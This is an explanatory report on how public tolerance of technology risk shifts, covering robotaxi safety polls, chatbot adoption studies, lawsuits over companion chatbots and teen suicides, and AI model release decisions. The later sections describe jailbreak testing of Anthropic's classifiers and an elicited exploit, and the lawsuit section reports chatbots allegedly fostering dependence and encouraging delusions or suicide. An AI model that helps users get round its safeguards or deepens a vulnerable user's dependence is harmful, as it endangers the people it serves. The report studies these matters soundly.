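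The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the period, and they often drove empty, so fewer people could be hurt in a crash. The San Francisco figure may also be too low, because cities differ in which crashes reach police records, as Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests. Deaths are too rare to estimate a reliable death rate from this amount of driving. By the rule of three, 50 million miles without a death would rule out only death rates above 6 per 100 million miles, about five times the American average.

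The evidence supports the belief that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do, but few residents could have learned this from what they saw. Waymo's cars had one reportable crash per 780,000 miles or so, while human drivers would have had one per 250,000 or so. At either rate, someone who travels 1,000 miles by robotaxi will almost certainly have no crash. Riders can judge whether a car brakes smoothly and stops for pedestrians, which is relevant, but they can't tell from this how often it crashes.

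IIHS published its study a year after GrowSF's second poll, so the study cannot have caused the rise in support. Waymo's analysis could have contributed. But if local safety figures were the main influence, people in Los Angeles should be at least as favourable as people in San Francisco, and they do not seem to be. Researchers at the University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County in spring 2026 and found that most doubted the safety of driverless services and only 5% had recently used one (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026). Waymo had been operating there since 2023, but it covers only part of the county.

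Cruise's departure also makes 2023 and 2025 harder to compare. In 2023 San Franciscans were judging two fleets, and Cruise's had a reputation for accidents and blocked streets. By 2025 Cruise's owner, General Motors, had pulled out, leaving Waymo with the only large robotaxi service in the country, according to InsideEVs. Some voters may have applied the same standard in both years but answered differently because the worse company was gone.

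Between the two polls, the data and the fleet improved and people gained more direct experience, so the polls can't show how much familiarity contributed. It probably did contribute, because opinion varies so much with use. To isolate its effect, someone would have to poll the same people before and after Waymo came to a city that never had Cruise.

### The rest of the country

Most Americans have not ridden in a driverless car, and 71% would be uncomfortable doing so, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026 (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Among people who had ridden in one, 40% said they would be very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. Some of that gap must come from who chooses to ride, since people who are afraid of driverless cars are unlikely to book one.

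The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, has asked drivers for years whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car.

| | Early 2017 | Late 2017 | Spring 2018 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid to ride | 78% | 63% | 73% | 71% | 55% | 68% | 66% | 61% |

The figures come from AAA's releases and from reports including Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018) and F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). They do not show the steady decline in fear expected from growing familiarity. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that the 2025 survey had 888 participants and a margin of error of 4.4 points. If the other surveys were of similar size, the drop from 66% to 61% could be chance, but the larger swings could not.

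Drivers' answers to AAA's questions about trust make the trend look worse. In spring 2018, 20% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving car and 7% were unsure, according to AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018). In 2023, only 9% would trust one and about a quarter were unsure, according to *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*. By 2025, trust had recovered only to 13%. Fear was also lower than in 2018, but much of that fall may reflect people moving to "unsure" or a change in how AAA worded the question.

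Similarly, the AAA Foundation's surveys found that between 2019 and 2025, drivers became significantly less comfortable with the idea of fully automated robotaxis, buses and private cars, but more comfortable with automated trains. The researchers think news coverage may have contributed to the drop in comfort, including reports of robotaxis that passed stopped school buses or drove through police scenes. Outside the few cities with a robotaxi service, most people know robotaxis largely through such stories, and news editors have little reason to cover uneventful rides.

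San Francisco and the country differ a little less than these numbers suggest, because GrowSF asked whether the city should allow the cars, while AAA and Pew asked people about riding in one. Someone too nervous to ride can still think others should be free to. The Marist Poll's *Majority of Americans Not Likely to Ride in Self-Driving Taxi* (2025) found that 45% said they were likely or very likely to try a service such as Waymo. In big cities, where people have more chance to see robotaxis but also more use for them, 31% said they were very likely to, compared with 3% in small towns.

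People can accept self-driving cars without demanding less safety from them. A June 2026 poll found that Texans supported the vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies (Ardary (2026), in *Poll*). Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of state highway safety officials, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. He has a point about the attention each kind of accident receives, but Americans also want ordinary cars to be safer. Participants in Fox-Glassman and Weber's survey wanted motor vehicles to be 7.9 times safer. Waymo's 81% reduction in injury crashes makes its cars about five times safer by that measure, although the survey asked about the risk of dying.

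### Whether accidents reset tolerance

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver, whose job was to take over if needed, had been looking at her phone. It also faulted Uber for doing too little about automation complacency.

Within weeks of Herzberg's death, AAA found that the share of drivers who were afraid had risen from 63% to 73%. Among millennials, who had been the most open to the technology, it rose from 49% to 64%. The overall figure was still 71% a year later, but by 2022 it had fallen to 55%, lower than before the crash. The effect therefore seems to have lasted more than one year but less than four. However, fear rose by 13 points between 2022 and 2023 without a comparable death, so the crash may not explain all of the 2018 rise.

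The Cruise accident had a much smaller effect on national opinion. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

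In AAA's surveys, 68% of Americans were afraid of self-driving cars early in 2023 and 66% early in 2024, so fear was no higher a few months after the accident than before it. In GrowSF's first poll, taken just before the accident, fewer than half of San Francisco's voters supported driverless cars. Support may have dropped that autumn, but within 22 months it was 23 points higher than in that poll. One possible reason is that regulators punished Cruise, the company responsible, and let Waymo keep operating, so residents could blame Cruise rather than the technology.

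Waymo's most serious recent failures in San Francisco involved cars blocking roads rather than crashing. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city, and more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. In 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles after one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and the water swept it into a creek.

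The Chronicle polled voters after the blackout and published the results a month after the recall. Only 18% were negative about self-driving cars, so neither event had turned the city against them, though nobody polled often enough to detect a short dip in support. Officials reacted more strongly. After dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic following the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, Mayor Daniel Lurie urged California to set tougher standards before letting operators expand (Axios, 2026).

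The officials were responding to a risk that crash rates per mile don't measure. Cars that share the same software can all fail at once for the same reason, whereas a human driver who panics in a blackout blocks one lane. Waymo told the city's supervisors in March 2026 that requests for remote help had surged during the blackout and delayed its responses. It said it had since adjusted its software and trained more of its emergency staff, but it would not disclose how many remote operators it had for each car.

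## Chatbots in everyday life and public opinion

In February 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots such as ChatGPT and 24% used one every day, while only about 5% had ridden in a driverless car. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), puts the share of chatbot users at 33% in 2024, although Pew worded the question a little differently then.

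People have become very familiar with chatbots, but they can use one for years without finding out how risky it is. A car crash is obvious, but someone who follows a chatbot's poor medical advice may never learn that it was poor, and emotional dependence can build up over months.

### How a technology settles into a home

Roger Silverstone, Eric Hirsch and David Morley set out domestication theory in a 1992 essay on televisions, telephones and home computers. They thought of a new device as something wild that a household has to tame, and divided the process into four phases. People acquire the technology (appropriation), give it a place in the home and decide what kind of thing it is (objectification), build it into their routines (incorporation), and show it or talk about it to outsiders (conversion). The household also makes rules about who may use it, when and for how long. Silverstone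 and his colleagues called the values behind these rules the household's "moral economy".

Two studies let us follow one use, emotional advice, through these phases. In *From Tutor to Confidant*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 36 American undergraduates from December 2022 to January 2024. In *Wild dreams and small routines*, Depounti and Natale (2025) interviewed 20 women who used Replika, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner.

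The students seem to have started using ChatGPT mainly for coursework, since they used it much less in the holidays. Some later turned to it as an emotional companion too. Replika's users had chosen a companion from the start, but they still had to decide what kind of thing it was. Many wondered whether it had feelings while insisting that it was only a machine.

People can make chatbots part of very ordinary activities. Loughborough University's *AI in everyday life* describes a woman it calls Julie, who can't decide what to cook and messages her chatbot from the supermarket. The chatbot suggests an ingredient, chats with her while she shops, and later takes her through the recipe. She feels less lonely, even though she knows the chatbot isn't real.

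Emotional use often stalls at the last phase. People talk readily about a chatbot that helps them at work, but psychologists who study problematic use ask whether people hide the extent of their use from family, friends or therapists. Depounti and Natale recruited the women they interviewed through online Replika groups, where the women could discuss their companions with other users. In Pew's February survey, 10% of adults said they used chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship. If some people don't report such use even in surveys, the true figures are higher.

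Televisions and early home computers changed little after people bought them, so families eventually settled into regular ways of using them. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) argues that this doesn't happen with chatbots, because the product keeps changing and users have to keep adjusting. A year of sensible advice from one model is therefore limited evidence that its replacement will also give sensible advice.

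Domestication theory explains well how a new technology stops feeling new and draws attention to the limits families set, but it does not measure how much risk they tolerate. A family that cooks with gas every day may be as careful about leaks as ever. Daily conversations with a chatbot could likewise reflect a larger benefit, a smaller perceived danger or a greater tolerance of danger, and the four phases of domestication would look the same in each case. Interviews with devoted users also leave out everyone who tried Replika, disliked it and deleted it.

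### Whether use makes people more accepting

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people with more experience of AI find it more acceptable. They registered the hypothesis and main analysis in advance. Their 589 American participants matched the population by sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant rated 12 applications, drawn at random from a list of either 50 personal or 50 organisational ones, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

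People with more general experience of AI gave higher acceptability ratings (correlation 0.22, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.30), but differences in that experience account for only about 5% of the variation in ratings. The link was often stronger for experience with the particular application, with a median correlation of 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for organisational ones.

These correlations can't show whether use or acceptance came first. Someone who sees nothing wrong with asking a chatbot for medical advice is more likely to try it, and a general enthusiasm for technology would increase both use and acceptance. Eriksson and colleagues point out that people often have no say in whether an organisation uses AI on them, so self-selection is a less convincing explanation for the correlation with organisational use. That correlation was also lower than the one for personal use, as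 one would expect if choice explains part of the latter. But self-selection could still affect the organisational correlation, because enthusiasts may notice AI more often or work in offices that use a lot of it.

Participants with more experience of an application also tended to see it as more beneficial and as less risky, dishonest or unnatural. These perceptions accounted for about 44% of the link between experience and acceptance. A good part of the difference in acceptance therefore seems to come from what people believe about AI rather than how much risk they will tolerate. The remaining 56% may include greater tolerance, but it also includes anything the tick-box questions missed.

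Researchers can better judge whether using a chatbot changes people's opinions when they decide who uses one and measure opinions before and after. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days asking a chatbot about their relationships with other people. By the end, they found it more acceptable for people to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots. On the rating scale, acceptance rose by only 0.17 points for seeking advice, but by 0.74 for sharing intimate information. Participants also felt closer to the chatbot and thought it more competent, but they did not find its replies more appropriate than on the first day.

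Every participant used some version of the chatbot, so the study has no comparison group of people who didn't use one. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected. About 10% of those who started the sessions dropped out, and they may have liked the chatbot less than those who stayed. Still, outside events are unlikely to have changed opinions this much in under a week. Participants had little time to learn whether the advice worked, so the results suggest that repetition can make intimate disclosure feel normal before people know whether it is wise.

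A chatbot's design can also lower perceived risk, even without repetition. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, ran an online experiment in which 1,256 people used a financial adviser chatbot. People who knew little about finance trusted the chatbot more if it seemed human-like, and therefore thought its advice less risky. The effect was reversed among people who knew a lot about finance. A companion chatbot that talks like a friend may therefore seem safe to a new user from the first conversation.

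Both positive and negative attitudes toward AI may weaken over time. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed 114 adults from June 2024 to August 2025. All had taken part in a five-week experiment, described in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), in which one group had to use a chatbot every day for social and emotional purposes and the other carried on as usual. Over the 14 months, negative attitudes fell from 3.45 to 3.17 on a five-point scale, and positive attitudes fell from 3.84 to 3.65. The average score for dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87 on a scale from 5 to 20.

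On average, participants came to feel less strongly about AI and to depend on it slightly more. This looks more like habituation than reassurance, because if they had seen good evidence that AI was safe, their positive attitudes would probably have risen or at least held steady. Participants varied a lot, and only 41% became more dependent.

A year after the five weeks of assigned use, the two groups did not differ significantly in their attitudes, dependence or problematic use (use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of life). But with groups of 69 and 45 people, the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, and the comparison group was free to use AI throughout. Suh and colleagues found that the reasons people gave for using AI in 2024 predicted problematic use a year later, especially among those who had come to use it to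 manage their feelings, while how often people used it mattered less.

### Opinion across whole countries

If using AI generally made people more comfortable with it, public opinion should have become more favorable as chatbots spread. Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) gives the full series. The last column of the table below adds the share of adults who told Pew they had used ChatGPT.

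| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned | Have used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | Not yet released |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | No figure |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 44% |

Concern and use both rose, but at different times. Nearly all the increase in concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. Fewer than one adult in five had tried it by then, so most of the newly concerned were probably reacting to what they had heard about AI. Use then more than doubled while concern hardly moved. The latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the changes in concern since 2023 are too small to interpret.

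Use could still have a real effect that these figures don't show. Suppose trying ChatGPT made a person 20 percentage points less likely to be mainly concerned. The share of adults who had used it grew by 26 points between 2023 and 2026, so the national figure would have fallen by only about five points (0.26 × 20). Other worries could easily have offset that drop, and Park reports that more Americans now fear AI will eliminate jobs.

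Ipsos, which polls people in about 30 countries, found a similar jump outside the United States. The share who said AI products and services made them nervous rose from 39% in late 2021 to 52% in mid-2023, and was 50% in 2024. Over the same three surveys, the share who thought such products had more benefits than drawbacks rose slightly, from 52% to 55%. The list of countries changed a little between surveys, which makes the small rise less reliable than the large one. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about jobs and inequality across 37 countries.

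People can be satisfied with chatbots and still worry about AI. In Pew's February survey, 30% of American adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Yet 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, compared with 16% who expected it to be good. They were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31% expecting AI to be bad for them and 23% expecting it to be good. People under 50 were about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, but 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

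A good experience with a chatbot can add to a person's worry about AI. Someone who watches a chatbot draft a decent report in a minute learns that it is useful, and also that an employer may soon need fewer people to write reports. Giving up the chatbot would not protect that person's job, and might make it less secure if colleagues kept using theirs.

People who know about AI's risks may still be willing to use it. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, surveyed 139 students, most of them in computing and data science. Those specialising in AI-related fields were more worried about risks that the survey named, such as bias and loss of privacy, but also more willing to adopt AI. They were less likely to recognise risks in descriptions of realistic products. General concern about AI may therefore be a poor predictor of how carefully someone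 uses a particular chatbot.

In February 2026, 20% of American adults said they got medical advice from chatbots. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that in June, 60% were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. These results may not conflict. Everyone who asks a chatbot about their health could belong to the comfortable 30%, or some may see a difference between asking ChatGPT at home, where they can ignore the answer, and having a clinic act on it. The same report found that Americans largely want a person to check what AI does in healthcare. Pew had also found 60% uncomfortable in December 2022, when it asked about people's own doctors relying on AI. The wording differed, but the two results give no sign that Americans became more comfortable with AI in the clinic after three and a half years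 of chatbots.

The national figures also differ from the results of the 14-month study. Negative attitudes among Suh and colleagues' participants fell clearly between August 2024 and August 2025, while the share of concerned Americans went from 51% to 50% between August 2024 and June 2025. The study's participants had volunteered for research on chatbots, and they answered different questions from those in the national surveys. Regular users may have become less negative while the rest of the country did not, but confirming this would require asking both groups the same questions over several years.

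### Companion chatbots and minors

Many American teenagers were using companion chatbots routinely by the spring of 2025. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families on technology, surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). It found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Silverstone and his colleagues had described a household that makes rules about a new device. Parents can see who is watching the television in the living room, but a teenager can talk to a companion on a phone late at night without the parents knowing that they might need a rule.

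In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that its chatbots had drawn him into a sexualised and emotionally dependent relationship. Other families brought cases, and in August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had hired its founders, agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others.

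In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they assessed the effects of companion chatbots on children. The next month, California passed a law that requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors to take breaks. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general did so on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

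The lawsuits probably changed what people knew about the danger more than how much danger they would accept. Few parents had considered this risk and accepted it, and most users could not have discovered it from their own experience because the worst outcomes are so rare. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate measures distress rather than harm caused by ChatGPT, but it shows how much more a company can see than any family can.

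The cases do not establish how often companion chatbots cause serious harm. Garcia's case ended in a settlement, so no jury decided whether Character.AI had caused her son's death, and the states have yet to prove their allegations against OpenAI. Prosecutors, legislators and companies became stricter, but the litigation had no visible effect on general opinion. Pew's measure of concern was 51% two months before Garcia sued and 52% in June 2026.

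They became stricter mainly about children. Starr inferred in 1969 that people accept far more risk from activities they choose, but few adults would treat a 14-year-old's choice to use a companion chatbot as informed consent. Companion chatbots have remained widely available to adults.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Legal costs and the loss of teenage users may have contributed. According to TechSpot, 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, which can be very private. A buyer won the platform at auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says that the service will keep running and that users' data will transfer to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of anyone under 18.

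## Withholding models from release, from GPT-2 to 2026

Character.AI barred teenagers from open-ended conversations only after millions of people had used its chatbots. Developers can also act earlier, by withholding a model from the public until they know more about the danger. Companies have done this since 2019, when the best models could write a few passable paragraphs, and what they withhold has changed several times.

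A language model's abilities are stored in its weights, also called parameters, the numbers it learns in training. If a company publishes the weights, anyone can download the model, run it and retrain it, and the company can't take it back. A model released this way is called open-weight. A company that instead keeps the weights on its own servers and answers requests over the internet can refuse some requests, watch for abuse and block users.

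### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had learned to write by predicting the next word in text from eight million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion.

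GPT-2 was not very reliable. OpenAI usually needed a few tries to get a good sample, and the model sometimes described fires burning under water. The company called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what it should publish.

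OpenAI released the next two sizes in May and August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff spent those nine months monitoring websites and anonymous forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but no working tools, and the talk had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI accepted that it was unlikely to spot governments or skilled criminals this way.

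Four outside institutions also studied the model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it could produce consistent propaganda. Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found its news stories. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version OpenAI had released in August and 6.07 for the one from May.

OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable detector of the model's writing would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, but its best detector in November caught about 95% of the full model's output. If one text in 100 is machine-written, and such a detector also wrongly flags 5% of human writing, then out of 10,000 texts it would flag 95 written by machines and 495 written by people, so 84% of the flagged texts would be human-written. OpenAI said the detector was not accurate enough to use alone.

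OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model anyway. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and wrote that it was more inclined to publish because the model's output was only slightly more credible than the August version's. Other groups had also copied GPT-2 or built larger models.

OpenAI gathered evidence before it decided to release the full model, but in February it had not said what level of misuse or what detection rate would determine its decision. The release was therefore not a clear case of relaxing a restriction because of evidence. By August, OpenAI no longer treated uncertainty as a reason to withhold the model, as it had in February, and planned to publish it within months unless misuse or a partner's findings changed its mind. The comparison of credibility scores also made the decision look better, because the full model scored only 0.19 points above the August version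 but 0.84 points above the May version.

### Whether the warning was overblown

Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated GPT-2's dangers. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) discusses the accusation that the company wanted hype, though its author, a former OpenAI intern, was shocked by how well the model wrote. In MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, questioned the fanfare. The digital rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected to its hinting at dangers without giving evidence.

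OpenAI's defenders answered that nobody could know the risk in advance. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, argued that developers had to set precedents for handling such models. An essay in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, accepted that people had long been able to fake media with tools like Photoshop, but argued that faking it had never been so easy and that social media had never been so influential. Solaiman and colleagues hoped that the delay would also let the public get used to trusting what they read a little less, in which case familiarity would have made people more careful.

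A precaution can be sensible even if the harm never comes, and this one delayed researchers' access to the largest model by nine months. EFF's criticism is harder to answer because OpenAI had listed possible harms without estimating how likely they were, so neither side could later show that the warning had been right or wrong. The lack of reported harm during those months is also weak evidence about the full model, because almost nobody outside OpenAI and its partners had access to it.

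### Interfaces, leaks and open weights

In June 2020, OpenAI gave approved users access to GPT-3 through an interface but kept the weights private. It dropped the waiting list in November 2021. The interface let OpenAI stop abuse and charge for every request. Caution and profit were both reasons to keep the weights private, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

Keeping weights private works only if nobody leaks them. In 2022 Stability AI began offering its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them online. That July, Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2, and use it commercially.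 It argued that openness would help developers and that outside scrutiny would make models safer. The leak may have made the decision easier, since the first LLaMA had been circulating for four months, but Meta did not base its argument on the leak.

In August 2025, OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. They reported that it still fell short of the company's fixed threshold for "High" capability, and that it would add little to the biological abilities of existing open models. OpenAI had not tested so directly in 2019 for the harm a hostile user could do with its model.

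### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video-software code that automated tools had tested five million times.

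Anthropic first gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had similar models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, in fields such as power, water and healthcare, bringing the total to about 200.

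Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for early access. Five years earlier, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had suggested that a neutral board should decide who gets early access, partly so that outside auditors would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Anthropic consulted the US government but chose the recipients itself.

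In its June announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards. It said that it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had. One week later it publicly released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards it called "robust enough for a general release". These statements are hard to reconcile. Anthropic may have received the last test results in between, or it may have worded the first announcement cautiously because it was still preparing the launch.

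Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Separate AI systems called classifiers check users' requests. If one concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model answers instead. Vetted security partners got Mythos 5, which has the hacking safeguards lifted. Anthropic was therefore withholding particular abilities from the public, whereas OpenAI had withheld a whole model in 2019.

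The safeguards depend on how well the classifiers resist jailbreaks, which are ways to get round them. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, and found none. If each hour counts as an independent trial, the rule of three excludes only success rates above about one per 333 hours. Criminals could easily work for longer than that. The UK's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. Anthropic expected someone to succeed eventually and relied on monitoring to catch attacks that got through.

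On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the models for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could do the same.

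The government lifted the order on 30 June. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. It still added a classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, although this meant refusing more of programmers' harmless requests.

Anthropic has kept widening access. From 21 August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs, but could not give it other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) presents this as much less risky than direct access. In October the company opened a programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

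Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Nine weeks is a short time for people to get used to a danger, and Anthropic had worked on the safeguards in between, doubling the staff assigned to them in the month before the launch. But it also wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could, and it had never published a figure that the safeguards had to meet. Outsiders can therefore see that the protection improved, but they can't tell whether Anthropic would have delayed the launch if the tests had gone somewhat worse.

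### Whether people still believed the warnings

Several people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later founded Anthropic. If the earlier warning had ruined their credibility, people would probably have dismissed the second one. Some did doubt the companies' motives. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors* complains that a few leading laboratories "tried to tell a story" in which open models are dangerous and their own guarded ones protect everyone. That complaint is about commercial interest, and anyone could make it without remembering GPT-2.

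Security teams and officials took the warning about Mythos seriously. Companies competed for access, and the US government at one point acted more strictly than Anthropic wanted. Anthropic had offered better evidence than OpenAI did in 2019, because the people who maintained the software could confirm the flaws and fix them. People might have been more skeptical of a warning with weaker evidence. These reactions don't show how much GPT-2 affected belief in later warnings. To measure that, researchers would have to give similar audiences the same new warning, remind only some of them of earlier warnings that came to nothing, and compare how many people in each group believed it.

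### The marginal risk argument

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 in June relied on marginal risk, which is the risk a new system adds to that of existing tools. On this argument, a company may release a model if the marginal risk is small, even if the total risk from the model and existing tools is large.

There is a good case for this, because a decision should depend on the difference it makes, and withholding a tool that criminals can get elsewhere mostly hurts honest users. If Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit as Fable 5, suspending Fable did little to keep the exploit from anyone, while people who used Fable for other work lost it for more than two weeks. OpenAI reasoned similarly in May 2019, when it released the second-smallest GPT-2 partly because many others could already train a model like it.

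But each release changes what is already available. Suppose a company releases ten models in a row, each 10% riskier than the one before. Compared with the previous model, each one adds a small risk that most people would tolerate. After ten releases, though, the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times what it was at the start. NASA's managers had likewise compared new O-ring damage with the damage they had already accepted.

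When several companies release models, the total risk can reach a level that none of them chose. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds little risk beyond that of its rivals' models, and the rivals can then cite its release to help justify their own. Some companies' written safety policies even tie their safeguards to what competitors do.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, has published scores for several open-weight models on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in web applications.

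| Open-weight model | Released | CVE-Bench score | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 26.7 | |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 36.0 | 35% |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | 42.2 | 17% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 50.5 | 20% |

The score rose by 89% in ten months, although the last two steps look modest. The rise was not uniform across tests, since Kimi K2 Thinking scored lower than gpt-oss on Cybench, another hacking test that CAISI used. The actual risk could fall while scores rise if defenders repair flaws faster than attackers find them, which was the purpose of giving defenders Mythos first. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but checking and repairing them took longer than finding them.

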